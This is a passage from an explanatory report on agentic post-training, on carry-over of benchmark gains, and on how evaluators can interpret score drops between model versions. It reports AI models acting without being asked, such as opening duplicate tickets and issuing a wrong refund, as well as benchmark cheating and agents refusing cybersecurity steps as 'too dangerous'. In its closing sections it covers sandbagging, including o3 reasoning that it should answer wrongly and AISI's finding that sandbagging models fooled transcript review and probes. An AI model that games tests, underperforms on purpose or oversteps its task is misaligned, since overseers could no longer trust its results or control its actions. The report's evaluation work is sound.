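- *Agent-World* (2026) compares its own 8-billion-parameter model with Qwen3-8B on 17 benchmarks. The largest gains were in long search and coding tasks, without any tuning for particular benchmarks.

All three papers promote their own methods. The two that give exact scores start from very low ones, so much of the improvement could come from learning to issue a valid tool call. Still, the papers make it unlikely that carry-over is specific to Surge AI's tasks or grading.

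### GPT-5.6 on private workflows

Models can also improve on public agentic tests while getting worse on private ones. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* compares GPT-5.5 with two GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, on 711 office workflows in fields such as airlines, logistics and manufacturing. The agent must look up records, apply a written policy and update a database, and it passes only if the final database is exactly right. Each model attempted each task five times, and Toloka averaged the results so that the six fields counted equally.

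| Comparison with GPT-5.5 at the same effort | Change (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sol, medium effort | −3.7 | −5.7 to −1.8 |
| Sol, extra-high effort | −4.0 | −5.9 to −2.1 |
| Terra, medium effort | −8.7 | −10.7 to −6.7 |
| Terra, extra-high effort | −6.7 | −8.8 to −4.7 |

For comparison, GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.4 by 3.0 points on the same tasks. Sol beat GPT-5.5 on seven of the eight public agentic tests that Toloka collected, and Terra beat it on six of seven.

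Toloka examined 123 cases in which GPT-5.5 had succeeded in at least four of five attempts and a GPT-5.6 model in at most one. In 39 to 43 of them, depending on the review, the new model took unnecessary actions, such as opening a duplicate ticket. In another 30 or 31, it wrote a wrong value. Together, these are 56% to 60% of the cases, which Toloka rounds up to two-thirds. The models almost never failed to find the necessary information. For example, one correctly calculated a customer's refund as $662 but then issued $697.

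These failures lowered the score, so they are not gaming, but they may have a related cause. If a training reward checks only that the required changes are present, it doesn't penalize extra ones, so it doesn't teach the model when to stop. OpenAI has not published enough about Sol's training to test this explanation. Opus 4.6 shows a similar tendency. Anthropic's system card describes it as sometimes "overly agentic", taking risky actions without asking the user first.

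Toloka sells data and evaluation, so it stands to benefit from its advice that companies retest models on their own workflows. But its analysis is careful. Toloka compared the models task by task and checked its own grading for faults, and correcting them moved the results by less than 0.2 points. All 11 other upgrades it examined, from seven developers, scored higher than their predecessors, so the test is not biased against new models in general.

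τ² Telecom, a customer-service test that also grades the final state, provides one partial independent check. In the public results that Toloka collected, GPT-5.5 scored 93.9% on it, Terra 86.3% and Sol 85.1%. A similar banking test slightly favoured GPT-5.6, so the decline does not extend to every test of this kind.

Toloka tested GPT-5.5 in April and May and GPT-5.6 in July, so it cannot rule out that hidden changes in how OpenAI served the models affected the scores. Six fields are also too few to show that the decline would appear in other kinds of work. A test that treats each field as one observation gives a p-value of 0.19 for Sol at medium effort.

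### How much of a typical gain survives

A reasonable estimate is that about a third of the gain on a developer's own tasks will carry over to other agentic tests, with a plausible range of a fifth to a half. This estimate rests mainly on one training run, although the smaller studies found results in the same direction. Some of the remaining gain is real skill with particular tools, which is useful to anyone who uses them.

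Gains on public benchmarks are more credible if the evaluator has checked for cheating. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 10.9 points higher than Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro. If Anthropic used the 731 public tasks, gaming would have to account for about 80 additional passes to explain the whole gain. Some models in Thaman's study took shortcuts often enough to make that possible, but gaming would have had to rise sharply from one version to the next without Anthropic's checks detecting it. Most of the gain is probably real improvement on tasks of this kind.

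The estimate doesn't apply to tasks near the limit of what a model can do, where honest success is rare and gaming raises scores the most. For Sol, METR's figures differ by a factor of more than 20, so they can't establish what fraction of the apparent gain is skill. A real gain on public tests also doesn't guarantee any gain on work where unnecessary actions do damage, as Toloka's results for the same model show.

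## Can developers train agents without losing mathematics?

Developers can probably keep most of a model's mathematical ability while training it as an agent, but published results don't show that any method fully removes the trade-off in a large model. The choice of training method matters. In *PivotRL*, reinforcement learning lowered AIME scores far less than imitating the same demonstrations did. Developers of large models also have to combine many skills in one model. Some train all the skills at once, while others train them separately or one after another and then combine them by distillation.

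### Training on everything at once

*DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a form of joint training that begins with specialists. DeepSeek used large-scale reinforcement learning to train separate models for mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agentic tasks, agentic coding and agentic search, all starting from the same pre-trained model. These specialists then generated training data for the final model. According to DeepSeek, a model trained on this data scored only slightly below the specialists, and further reinforcement learning closed the gap.

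That further training was a single stage of thousands of steps that mixed reasoning problems, agentic tasks and training on human preferences. Rewards for both mathematics problems and agentic tasks depended on the result, the length of the answer and consistent use of one language. Because the mixture still includes mathematics, an update that harms the model's mathematical ability soon lowers its rewards on those problems, and later updates can repair the damage.

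The share of training weight needed to preserve mathematical performance depends on how strongly mathematics conflicts with agentic work. In the earlier example, where the gradients for the two skills were 120 degrees apart, mathematical performance got worse when mathematics had a fifth of the training weight. It would hold steady at a third and improve above that.

DeepSeek states that the mixed stage balances the skills and avoids the forgetting common in training with successive stages. The final model did well at both mathematics and agentic work, although Speciale, the version trained on reasoning alone, scored higher in mathematics. Without a version trained in stages for comparison, these results can't show whether mixing prevented forgetting.

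DeepSeek also found that the best penalty for drifting from the original model varies by subject. Mathematics sometimes improved more with a weak penalty or none, so using a strong penalty in every subject could protect old skills but slow progress in mathematics. Post-training as a whole cost more than 10% as much as pre-training.

### Training in stages, then restoring earlier skills

The GLM-5 team trained the model in stages. The reasoning stage used roughly equal parts mathematics, science, code and problems solved with tools, and the team reports steady gains in all four. The next stage trained the model to act as an agent on coding and search tasks, including tasks in over 10,000 software environments. A general stage then focused on accuracy, tone and writing, and a final stage aimed to restore earlier skills.

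This stage uses on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and a teacher scores each token. The teachers are versions of the model saved at the end of earlier stages, and the prompts come from those stages' training sets. For each token the student writes, the advantage is

advantage = log( teacher's probability / student's probability )

Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 0.5. If the teacher would have given it 0.1, the advantage is about −1.6 and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher would have given it 0.8, the advantage is about +0.5 and training makes the token more likely. Each token gets its own advantage, which shows where the student departed from the teacher, whereas in ordinary agentic training every token in an attempt shares one advantage.

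Distillation also needs fewer attempts per problem. The reasoning stage compared groups of 32 attempts, but a teacher can score a single attempt, so the team used one attempt for each of 1,024 prompts per update. The student learns from its own answers, which *RL's Razor* suggests should cause less forgetting than copying a teacher's text.

The team's description of this stage includes no before-and-after scores, so the stage's benefit to mathematics is unknown. Restoring mathematics may also have weakened the model as an agent, since the team lists the fine-tuning, reasoning and general training stages as sources of the recovered skills, but not the agentic stage.

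### Distillation from many specialists

DeepSeek has since given up its mixed stage. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation from more than ten specialists replaced it entirely. The student minimizes

loss = Σ wᵢ · KL(student ‖ teacherᵢ)

where wᵢ is the weight of each teacher. The mathematics specialist guides the student on mathematics problems, and the coding specialist guides it on programming.

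The GLM-5 formula uses only the token the student wrote. DeepSeek considers this shortcut noisy and prone to destabilizing training, so it compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for every token in a vocabulary of over 100,000. Storing all those probabilities would take too much memory, so DeepSeek saves each teacher's last internal state and recalculates the probabilities when needed. It keeps the teachers in shared storage and loads each one on demand.

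DeepSeek says that distillation avoids the loss of performance often seen with mixed reinforcement learning. But about six months earlier, *DeepSeek-V3.2* claimed that the mixed stage balanced the skills effectively. DeepSeek evidently came to think that mixing reduced performance, though its description of the new method does not directly compare the two.

DeepSeek's V4 models are better than V3.2 at both mathematics and agentic work. V3.2 scored 78.3% on IMOAnswerBench and 46.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, while V4-Pro scored 89.8% and 67.9% at its highest effort. Size can't be the whole explanation. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters to V3.2's 671 billion, but V4-Flash has only 284 billion and still scored 88.4% and 56.9%. The V4 models also have a different architecture, newer pre-training data and room for longer reasoning. Any of these could have raised the scores, so the improvement can't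 be credited to distillation.

### What distillation can lose

A controlled comparison on a small model supports DeepSeek's preference for distillation, but also shows that distillation can substantially reduce mathematics performance. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B on three sets of mathematics problems, including GSM8K's school word problems, and measured their average score on three harder school competition tests, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC23. The published drops in score imply that the original model averaged about 79%.

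| Training | Change on the harder tests (points) |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on one problem set | −11.4 |
| Distillation from one of those models | −8.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on two or three sets mixed | −15.7 |
| Distillation from two or three of those models | −11.2 |
| Distillation from the larger Qwen3-32B, on one problem set | −3.0 |

Distillation lost about 4.5 points less than mixed reinforcement learning on the same combinations of data. Students distilled from a single teacher kept 97% of their teachers' scores on easier tests that were closer to the training problems, so a developer who checked only those tests would have missed the losses.

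Wang and colleagues divided the tests in a way that somewhat exaggerates the losses. They classed a test as outside the training range if at least one of the models trained on a single set scored 97% or less of the original score on it, which guaranteed some loss among those models. This doesn't explain the advantage of distillation over mixing, because both methods were evaluated on the same tests.

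All the training in this comparison was mathematical, so it doesn't measure the effect of agentic tasks. It shows that including some mathematics in the training data is not enough to protect performance on harder problems. A stronger teacher helped, but with Qwen3-32B as its teacher, the student still fell below its starting level on the hard tests, even though Qwen3-32B generally outscored it on them. Using a more capable teacher and broader training data together eliminated the loss.

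A model that retains separate skills may also fail to combine them. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues distilled coding and long-context skills into one student model. It improved on all three tests of the separate skills, but on coding tasks with long inputs it scored about the same as before training.

### Replay

Replay returns to earlier material during new training so the model doesn't drift away from it. Wang and colleagues tried a version that explicitly preserves the original model's behaviour during distillation. Compared with plain distillation, it raised scores on five of eight tests outside the training range and lowered performance only slightly on the trained tasks. On AIME 2025, the student scored higher than both the original model and its teacher.

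Scores on three of the eight tests did not improve, so replay doesn't protect everything. Replay also takes up training time that could go to new tasks. The final stage of GLM-5's training uses a related method that reuses old prompts but has the student model write new answers to them, so the training targets its current mistakes.

### Recovering skills lost during an agentic run

A model can also forget skills within a single agentic training run, and *Agentic-OPD* uses distillation to recover them. After 500 steps, the final version of its 3-billion-parameter search agent solved 2,808 validation questions, while at least three of the 100 saved versions solved 4,553, or 62% more.

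Even requiring three successes doesn't rule out luck. If each version independently had a 5% chance of solving a question, there would be an 88% chance that at least three of 100 versions solved it. Successive versions of one model are not independent, so the real effect of luck is hard to calculate.

Agentic-OPD starts from the version with the best validation score and treats every saved version as a possible teacher. Training then repeats four steps:

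1. Test the student and choose the saved version that solves the most questions the student gets wrong. Questions that recent teachers also failed count for more.
2. Have the student and the teacher each attempt a batch of training problems several times, and keep the problems on which the teacher succeeds more often.
3. Take the student's failed attempts at these problems and move its token probabilities towards the teacher's. Text returned by tools doesn't count.
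4. After a fixed number of updates, test the student again and choose the next teacher.

A model with a lower score can be the more useful teacher. In one run, the version from step 490 scored 54.9% and could solve 57 of the questions the best student missed. The version from step 250 scored only 52.75% but could solve 78 of them.

Across seven sets of search questions, the method improved on reinforcement learning alone by an average of 2.6 to 7.4 points, depending on the starting model. It also raised the scores of a 3-billion-parameter model trained to solve mathematics problems with Python, from 7.9% to 15.1% on AIME 2024 and from 12.3% to 15.5% on AIME 2025, averaged over 32 attempts. These are low scores from a small model that was learning mathematics as an agentic task, so they don't show that the method would preserve a strong model's ability to solve problems without tools.

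The student model also loses some correct answers during the recovery. On 2,000 validation questions, one model regained 60 correct answers and lost 45 others. The net gain of 15 could easily be chance, especially since the researchers had chosen that version of the model for its score on the same questions.

The main drawback is the extra sampling. The student and the teacher both attempt every problem, and training discards most of the results. If a tenth of the student's attempts pass the filters, each one used for training requires 20 attempts, counting the teacher's. Averaging the parameters of saved versions of the model takes less compute because it needs no further training, and it achieved about half the gain on two of the search tests.

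Saved versions can restore only skills that at least one of them still has. If the model lost some mathematics early in the run, all later versions may lack it. A developer could guard against this by also using the model from before agentic training as a teacher.

### Removing the conflict between gradients

The methods described so far repair or dilute the damage from conflicting updates. Gradient projection tries to prevent it by removing the part of each gradient that opposes the other. In *MCPDisCo*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied this to agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for outside services to offer tools. They trained Qwen3-4B with one reward for relevant and coherent reasoning, applied only to the reasoning tokens, and another for correct tool calls, applied only to the tool-call tokens.

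Let g_R be the gradient for reasoning and g_T the gradient for tool use. If their dot product is negative, the method replaces them with

g′_R = g_R − [ (g_R · g_T) / ‖g_T‖² ] g_T

g′_T = g_T − [ (g_T · g_R) / ‖g_R‖² ] g_R

and updates the model with g′_R + g′_T. If the dot product is zero or positive, it leaves both gradients unchanged. After the correction, each new gradient is perpendicular to the other original gradient, so a very small step along one no longer reverses progress on the other.

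Developers could use the same formulas for mathematics and agentic work. In the earlier example with gradients 120 degrees apart, projection would slow progress on agentic work by about a seventh, from 0.7 to 0.6, and turn a loss of 0.2 on mathematics into a gain of 0.15. These figures assume infinitely small training steps, but real steps are larger, and Du and colleagues note that projection doesn't guarantee steady improvement.

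They tested the method on LiveMCPBench, which has 95 everyday tasks and uses the same 70 services as the training.

| Version | Tasks solved | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15 | 15.8 |
| Separate rewards, no projection | 21 | 22.1 |
| Projection, no separate rewards | 23 | 24.2 |
| Both | 25 | 26.3 |

With projection added to separate rewards, the model solved four more tasks. Each result comes from a single run, so the gain is weak evidence that projection helped. Results on other agentic tests were mixed. Accuracy on MCP-Atlas, which uses different services, rose from 1.9% to 4.0%. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, the score rose from 13.2% to 15.1% on the easiest level but fell from 10.5% to 7.0% on the next one, although the abstract claims consistent gains.

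Du and colleagues did not test mathematics. A developer would have to include mathematics problems in every update to protect it this way, and calculate a separate gradient for them, which would take a lot of computation in a very large model. The benefit may also be small. Conflicts in *MCPDisCo* were intermittent, and the two gradients were usually close to perpendicular, as in earlier studies of interference, which leaves little for projection to remove.

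### Separate models or separate modes

A developer can also accept the trade-off and release one model for mathematics and another for agentic work. Each can then have its own training data and length penalty, and training one doesn't affect the other because they share no parameters. DeepSeek did this with Speciale. But the developer has to train and serve two models, and someone has to choose between them for each request. The choice is harder for tasks that need both skills, such as a long engineering project with difficult calculations.

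The advantage of a specialist may also be short-lived. Speciale scored 84.5% on IMOAnswerBench, and the general-purpose V4-Flash passed it about six months later.

Separate modes within one model are a cheaper alternative when the problem is shorter reasoning. DeepSeek trained specialists for three levels of effort, with different length penalties and context limits, and the final V4 models support all three. V4-Pro's scores show how differently the levels affect mathematics and agentic work:

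| Benchmark | No thinking (%) | High effort (%) | Maximum effort (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT February 2026 | 31.7 | 94.0 | 95.2 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 35.3 | 88.0 | 89.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 59.1 | 63.3 | 67.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.6 | 79.4 | 80.6 |

With thinking turned off, V4-Pro scores over 50 points lower on both mathematics tests but less than nine points lower on the agentic ones. A user can therefore save tokens by turning thinking off for routine agentic work and still use long reasoning for mathematics. If training has removed an ability, switching modes won't restore it, because all modes use the same parameters.

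### The missing comparison at large scale

DeepSeek-V4 is strong at both mathematics and agentic work, but to show that its method removed the trade-off, DeepSeek would need to compare the model's mathematics with that of the same model without the agentic training. Training a frontier model twice would be extremely expensive.

Developers could provide much of the evidence without another training run. The GLM-5 team already had the saved versions from each stage, because it used them as teachers. Testing them on the same mathematics problems with the same token limit would show how much mathematical ability the model lost in the agentic stage and how much the final distillation restored. DeepSeek could compare its mathematics specialist with the final V4 model to measure how much ability was lost in combining the skills.

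The mixing proportions matter too. *GLM-5* says only that the team mixed the distillation prompts "in appropriate proportions", and *DeepSeek-V4* says that a teacher's weight typically depends on its relative importance. Without the figures, other developers can't tell how much of the training had to go to mathematics to protect it.

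## How should an evaluator read a lower score in a new version?

An evaluator should first check whether the drop persists in a fair rerun before asking whether the new version has lost an ability. The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most resource-intensive. Anyone with access to both versions can do most of them, but retraining a closed model usually requires the developer's help.

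### Rerun both versions under the same conditions

The first step is to rerun both versions in one harness, with the same problems, tools, token limit and grading. Published tables often don't keep all of these the same, and Marie notes that the new model may also get the more carefully tuned setup. Such tuning usually favours the new model, so a drop that appears anyway deserves attention.

Identical settings aren't always fair, however. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is best-practice guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI. It recommends that grading always stay the same, but that evaluators decide how strictly to fix prompts and settings based on their purpose. A company replacing the model inside existing software should test with its old prompt, because the software will keep sending it. An evaluator who wants to know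 what the new version can do should give each version a prompt that suits it.

NAAIMES also advises tuning prompts on different problems from those used for the final score. Its rule of thumb is to tune on 70% to 80% of the problems and score on the rest. On AIME this would leave only six to nine problems for scoring, so tuning on an earlier year's exam makes more sense.

Testing a third model that has not changed helps. If its score also falls, the problem is probably in the test or the grader. Fronset's *Before Blaming the Model, Check Whether the Whole Task Moved* gives an example from October 2026, when every measured model's score moved in the same direction on several tasks. Fronset sells a service based on these scores and did not identify the cause, but the check is sensible and takes little effort.

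### Compare the versions problem by problem

A small change in the total score can hide large gains and losses on individual questions. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 questions 50 times each, changing only the model's name in the request. They counted a question as reliably changed if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant. To see how many reliable changes chance would produce, they shuffled the version labels 1,000 times, and at least 95% of the shuffles produced none.

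Between GPT-5.5 and Sol, the score on 100 hard olympiad problems fell from 53.0% to 48.9%. Variation between runs can't explain the drop, because with 5,000 attempts per version, it gives the difference a standard error of at most one point. Sol did reliably worse on 15 problems and reliably better on nine. But if each of those 24 problems had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 31% of the time. Sol is therefore worse on these problems at these settings, but these results don't establish whether it is worse at olympiad mathematics in general.

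This pair fits the claimed pattern better than any of the four release pairs examined earlier, because Sol also beat GPT-5.5 on most public agentic tests. But Sol did worse on Toloka's private workflows, and outsiders don't know what else changed in its training.

A single run would have been a poor way to identify which problems regressed. Xu and Wu picked one attempt per question at random and found 175 cases, across all their comparisons, where a right answer became wrong. Only 87 of these were reliable regressions, and the single runs missed another 115 reliable regressions. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a similar problem with smaller open models, where single runs missed 42% of the reliably changed questions and wrongly flagged 25% of the unchanged ones.

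Evaluators who can run each version only once should at least count the problems that only one version solved. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends a one-sided sign test, which checks only whether the new version is worse. If the new version loses five problems and gains none, the p-value is 3.1%, half the two-sided figure. The one-sided test is legitimate if the evaluator chose it before seeing the scores. The method can detect a drop of 0.3 points with many thousands of questions, but no statistical test can detect so small a drop with 30 problems.

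### Compare scores at equal thinking, and read the transcripts

The next step is to run each version at several effort levels and plot its score against the average number of tokens it used. If both versions fall on the same curve, the new one scores lower because it uses fewer tokens by default. If the new version's curve is lower everywhere, lower token use doesn't explain the drop.

Models at the same effort level can write very different numbers of tokens, so the level is a poor substitute for a token count. Xu and Wu set every model to medium effort, but GPT-5.4 wrote an average of 7,653 tokens per olympiad problem and GPT-5.5 wrote 3,705. GPT-5.5 still scored 7.3 points higher, so shorter answers aren't always worse. Sol wrote 3,766 tokens, almost the same as GPT-5.5, so shorter reasoning is unlikely to explain its lower score. Sol might still catch up at a higher effort level, which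 Xu and Wu did not test.

Evaluators should then read the failed answers and sort them into wrong answers, refusals, cut-off answers and format errors. On the olympiad problems, neither GPT-5.5 nor Sol refused or ran out of tokens, and Sol made no format errors, so its lost points were wrong answers. The same study found a different cause on IFBench, which tests whether models follow exact instructions. Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict grading, but only 0.04 points below under a looser rule that allows differences in surface formatting.

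Refusals are easy to miss in agentic transcripts. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) gives a worked example from a cybersecurity test with an unexpectedly low score. The transcripts showed agents declining steps as "too dangerous" or giving up halfway. Searching for words such as "sorry" missed some of these refusals, so the researchers used a language model to classify each attempt. They also suggest reading attempts that hit a limit and cases where a model solved a hard task but failed an easier one.

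Faults in the test can lower a score just as much. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, cite a scoring bug that led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. In their own study of a customer-service test, they found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had led to an underestimate of nearly 50% in how often agents succeeded in all five attempts at a task.

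### Test fresh problems, then try to restore the ability

If the gap remains, the evaluator should give both versions a new test of the same skill, preferably one written after both had finished training, so that neither could have memorized the answers. Some problems should also be harder, so that neither version scores close to the maximum. To choose their tests, Xu and Wu looked for questions that at least one model answered correctly between 10% and 90% of the time. They sampled 30 questions from each set and found 21 such questions in the olympiad set but only eight in GPQA Diamond.

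Private questions protect against memorization for longer. According to Defense One (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started a voluntary testing programme that uses unseen data. It begins with image analysis, so it can't yet settle a dispute about mathematics.

If the new version still scores lower on fresh problems when both versions do the same amount of thinking, evaluators should try to restore the old score, first with other prompts and a few worked examples, then with brief retraining. They should also give the old version the same retraining, since it might improve just as much and leave the gap unchanged.

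### Check the agentic gain as strictly

The agentic scores need the same rerun, plus a search for cheating. NIST suggests using several AI reviewers that are given the intended solution and err toward flagging too much, with people dismissing the false alarms. It advises evaluators to discard attempts that break the rules if there are only a few, and to mark them as failures automatically if there are many. Publishing honest and cheating passes separately is better, because readers can then apply either rule. METR's estimates for Sol show how much the choice of rule can matter.

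Differences in internet access can also spoil a comparison. NIST learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they ran SWE-bench Verified offline, while its own agents had internet access. NIST now runs coding tests offline.

Finally, the evaluator should run both versions on private tasks that resemble the intended work and have people check some of the results. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study in which project maintainers would have rejected half of the SWE-bench solutions that passed the tests.

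### Which results point to which explanation

More than one explanation can be true at once, so the table is best read as a way of dividing up the drop.

| Explanation for the drop | Result that would support it | Result that would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The gap shrinks or reverses in repeated runs, and about as many problems improve as get worse | The gap persists over many attempts, and clearly more problems get worse than improve |
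| Less thinking | The new version uses fewer tokens, and the gap closes when both use the same number | The gap is the same at every number of tokens |
| Harness or grading | The gap disappears in a shared harness, with a suitable prompt or under looser grading | The gap stays the same in several harnesses that suit both versions |
| Contamination of the old version | The gap appears on old public problems but not on fresh ones of equal difficulty | The gap is just as large on fresh problems |
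| Ability not shown | A new prompt, a few examples or very brief retraining restores the score | Nothing rules it out completely, but repeated failure to restore the score makes it unlikely |
| Real loss of ability | The gap survives fresh problems, equal thinking, several prompts and brief retraining | The new version matches the old one under fair conditions without retraining |
| Deliberate underperformance | Brief training on correct answers raises the score far more than it does for comparable models | No current test rules it out completely |

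### An invented case

Suppose a developer reports that its new version scores 91% on 30 mathematics problems, down from 96%, and 60% on 200 agentic tasks, up from 50%. All the numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator reruns both versions in one harness, with 20 attempts at each mathematics problem, and gets the same scores. Further tests give these results:

| Test | Old version (%) | New version (%) |
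|---|---|---|
| Original 30 problems, default effort | 96 | 91 |
| Same answers, looser format grading | 96 | 92 |
| Original problems, equal tokens, looser grading | 96 | 95 |
| 100 fresh, harder problems, default effort | 62 | 55 |
| 100 fresh, harder problems, equal tokens | 62 | 61 |
| 200 public agentic tasks, all passes | 50 | 60 |
| 200 public agentic tasks, cheating counted as failure | 49 | 56 |
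| 400 private agentic tasks, after removing cheating | 40 | 45 |

The success rate fell from 100% to 70% on each of six problems, rose from 40% to 55% on each of two, and stayed at 100% on the other 22, for an average drop of five points. The standard error from variation between runs is only 1.1 points, so the new version really does worse on these problems. Including variation from the choice of problems raises the standard error to 2.4 points. The drop is just over twice that, so it is borderline evidence that the new version is worse at competition mathematics in general.

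The transcripts contain no refusals or cut-off answers. Six of the 600 answers are correct but in the wrong format, which accounts for one point of the drop. The new version writes 9,000 tokens per problem, compared with 15,000 for the old one. When the evaluator raises the new version's effort until both write about 15,000, its score reaches 95%. The remaining one-point gap is within the variation between runs.

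Contamination is unlikely to explain the lower score, because the default gap is still seven points on fresh problems that neither version could have seen. With equal tokens, the gap shrinks to one point, and these problems are hard enough to reveal a substantial loss of ability. The new version seems to have kept its mathematical ability but to use too few tokens by default, though the test could have missed a loss of a point or two.

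Cheating explains three points of the ten-point agentic gain. On the private tasks, the new version solves 50 that the old one failed and fails 30 that the old one solved, a net gain of five points. A sign test gives a p-value of about 3%, so the agentic improvement is probably real, but half the reported ten points.

The evidence would instead indicate a real loss if the new version still scored 55% on the fresh problems with equal tokens, and neither prompts nor brief retraining raised its score. To blame agentic training for the loss, the developer would still have to test saved versions from immediately before and after that stage.

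### What the answer changes for users and developers

In the invented case, a user can raise the effort setting for mathematics and pay for the extra tokens. A new prompt may be enough to fix a format problem, but until someone fixes it, software that parses the model's output will fail just as it would on a wrong answer. If the new version really is worse at mathematics, the user might keep the old version for mathematics and use the new one for agentic work. This may only work for a while, because developers withdraw old models.

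Developers should report regressions beside gains, along with token counts, the number of attempts, and the number of problems on which the new version did better or worse. Even a large improvement normally comes with some losses. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that Qwen3 scored 7.5 points higher than Qwen2.5 on 5,000 mathematics problems but failed 180 that the older model had solved.

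Averages can also hide a loss in a whole subject. Cacioli found that Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 on MMLU-Pro but did worse in physics. Such a loss is easier to overlook in a composite index. If an index averages nine tests equally, and eight rise by one point while mathematics falls by five, the index rises by a third of a point. Developers and index publishers should therefore also publish the separate scores.

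Publishing transcripts would let outsiders check the explanation for a drop. NIST suggests releasing them for a representative subset of tasks, so that the rest can stay private. After people discovered that agents could find official fixes in the SWE-bench repositories' history, outsiders used public transcripts to work out how much this had affected the leaderboard. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announces a draft, released for comment in January 2026, that includes more general advice on analysing and reporting results.

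### A lower score is not evidence of safety

A lower score on a narrow test doesn't show that a model has lost a dangerous ability. A new version might do worse on short questions about hacking but be better at carrying out an attack, because agentic training has taught it to use a terminal and recover from errors. Safety evaluators therefore need to test long tasks as well as the knowledge behind them.

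An evaluator needs to find out the most a model can do, whereas a customer mainly cares about what it usually does. Capability elicitation means trying to bring out a model's full ability, for example with better prompts, tools, several attempts or an agent harness. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a checklist for such experiments, which includes choosing a baseline, running a pilot study and recording both failed and successful attempts. According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, research indicates that elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. A drop of a few points at default settings is small compared with that improvement.

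NAAIMES asks evaluators to record whether safeguards were on and to justify the choice. This matters when a low score comes from refusals, as in the cybersecurity example above. The refusals may protect the public, but someone who gets around them could still use the ability. If a developer has tried to remove an ability, as Anthropic did with some of Claude Opus 4.7's cyberattack skills, only a determined effort to elicit it can show how far the removal succeeded.

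A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that scoring too well on physics questions would bring a penalty, and that it should answer some wrongly. Shorter thinking or noise is far more likely to explain an ordinary drop in a mathematics score. Sandbagging is worth testing for when a low score would allow a developer to release a model or relax its safeguards.

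AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes how hard it is to tell whether a model is underperforming on purpose. One team trained five models, some to underperform on particular evaluations and others as honest decoys. A second team tried to tell them apart with ten methods. Reading transcripts failed because the sandbagging models closely imitated weaker ones, and prompts meant to make them confess were unreliable. Probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, worked better until the first team gave its models odd behaviours that set off false alarms.

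In AISI's experiments, training a model on a single correct example from the evaluation restored full performance in every case. It also raised the scores of honest models, so recovery after brief retraining doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. Retraining does give a better estimate of what the model can do, which is often what a safety decision requires, but outside evaluators often can't retrain a model. AISI also cautions that its models were artificially trained to underperform, and that real sandbagging might look different.

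### Whether to retire an old benchmark

Evaluators have good reasons to retire a saturated benchmark. It does not rank strong models reliably, and leaked answers or faulty questions can distort the small differences that remain. NAAIMES advises evaluators to watch for saturation when they choose tests. Running the benchmark also costs money, and questions that both versions always answer correctly add no evidence about a drop.

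But a developer that drops a test just after its score falls also hides the fall. A test that is too easy for ranking models can still reveal regressions, because new failures stand out when the old version solved almost everything. Cacioli found that most of the questions that got worse were ones the older model had usually answered correctly, although such questions have little room to improve.

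Shortening an old test may be better than abandoning it. Kübler and colleagues cut MMLU-Pro by almost half and kept most of the questions on which their models disagreed. But they were comparing a model with compressed copies of itself, and a newly trained version might fail questions that the shorter test leaves out.

The best policy is probably to remove a saturated benchmark from headline rankings but keep running it privately to check for regressions. Developers should decide whether and when to retire a test before they see the new version's score. If they retire it, they should still publish that score as the test's last public result. If a test is far from saturated and its questions are sound, a lower score is a reason to keep it.
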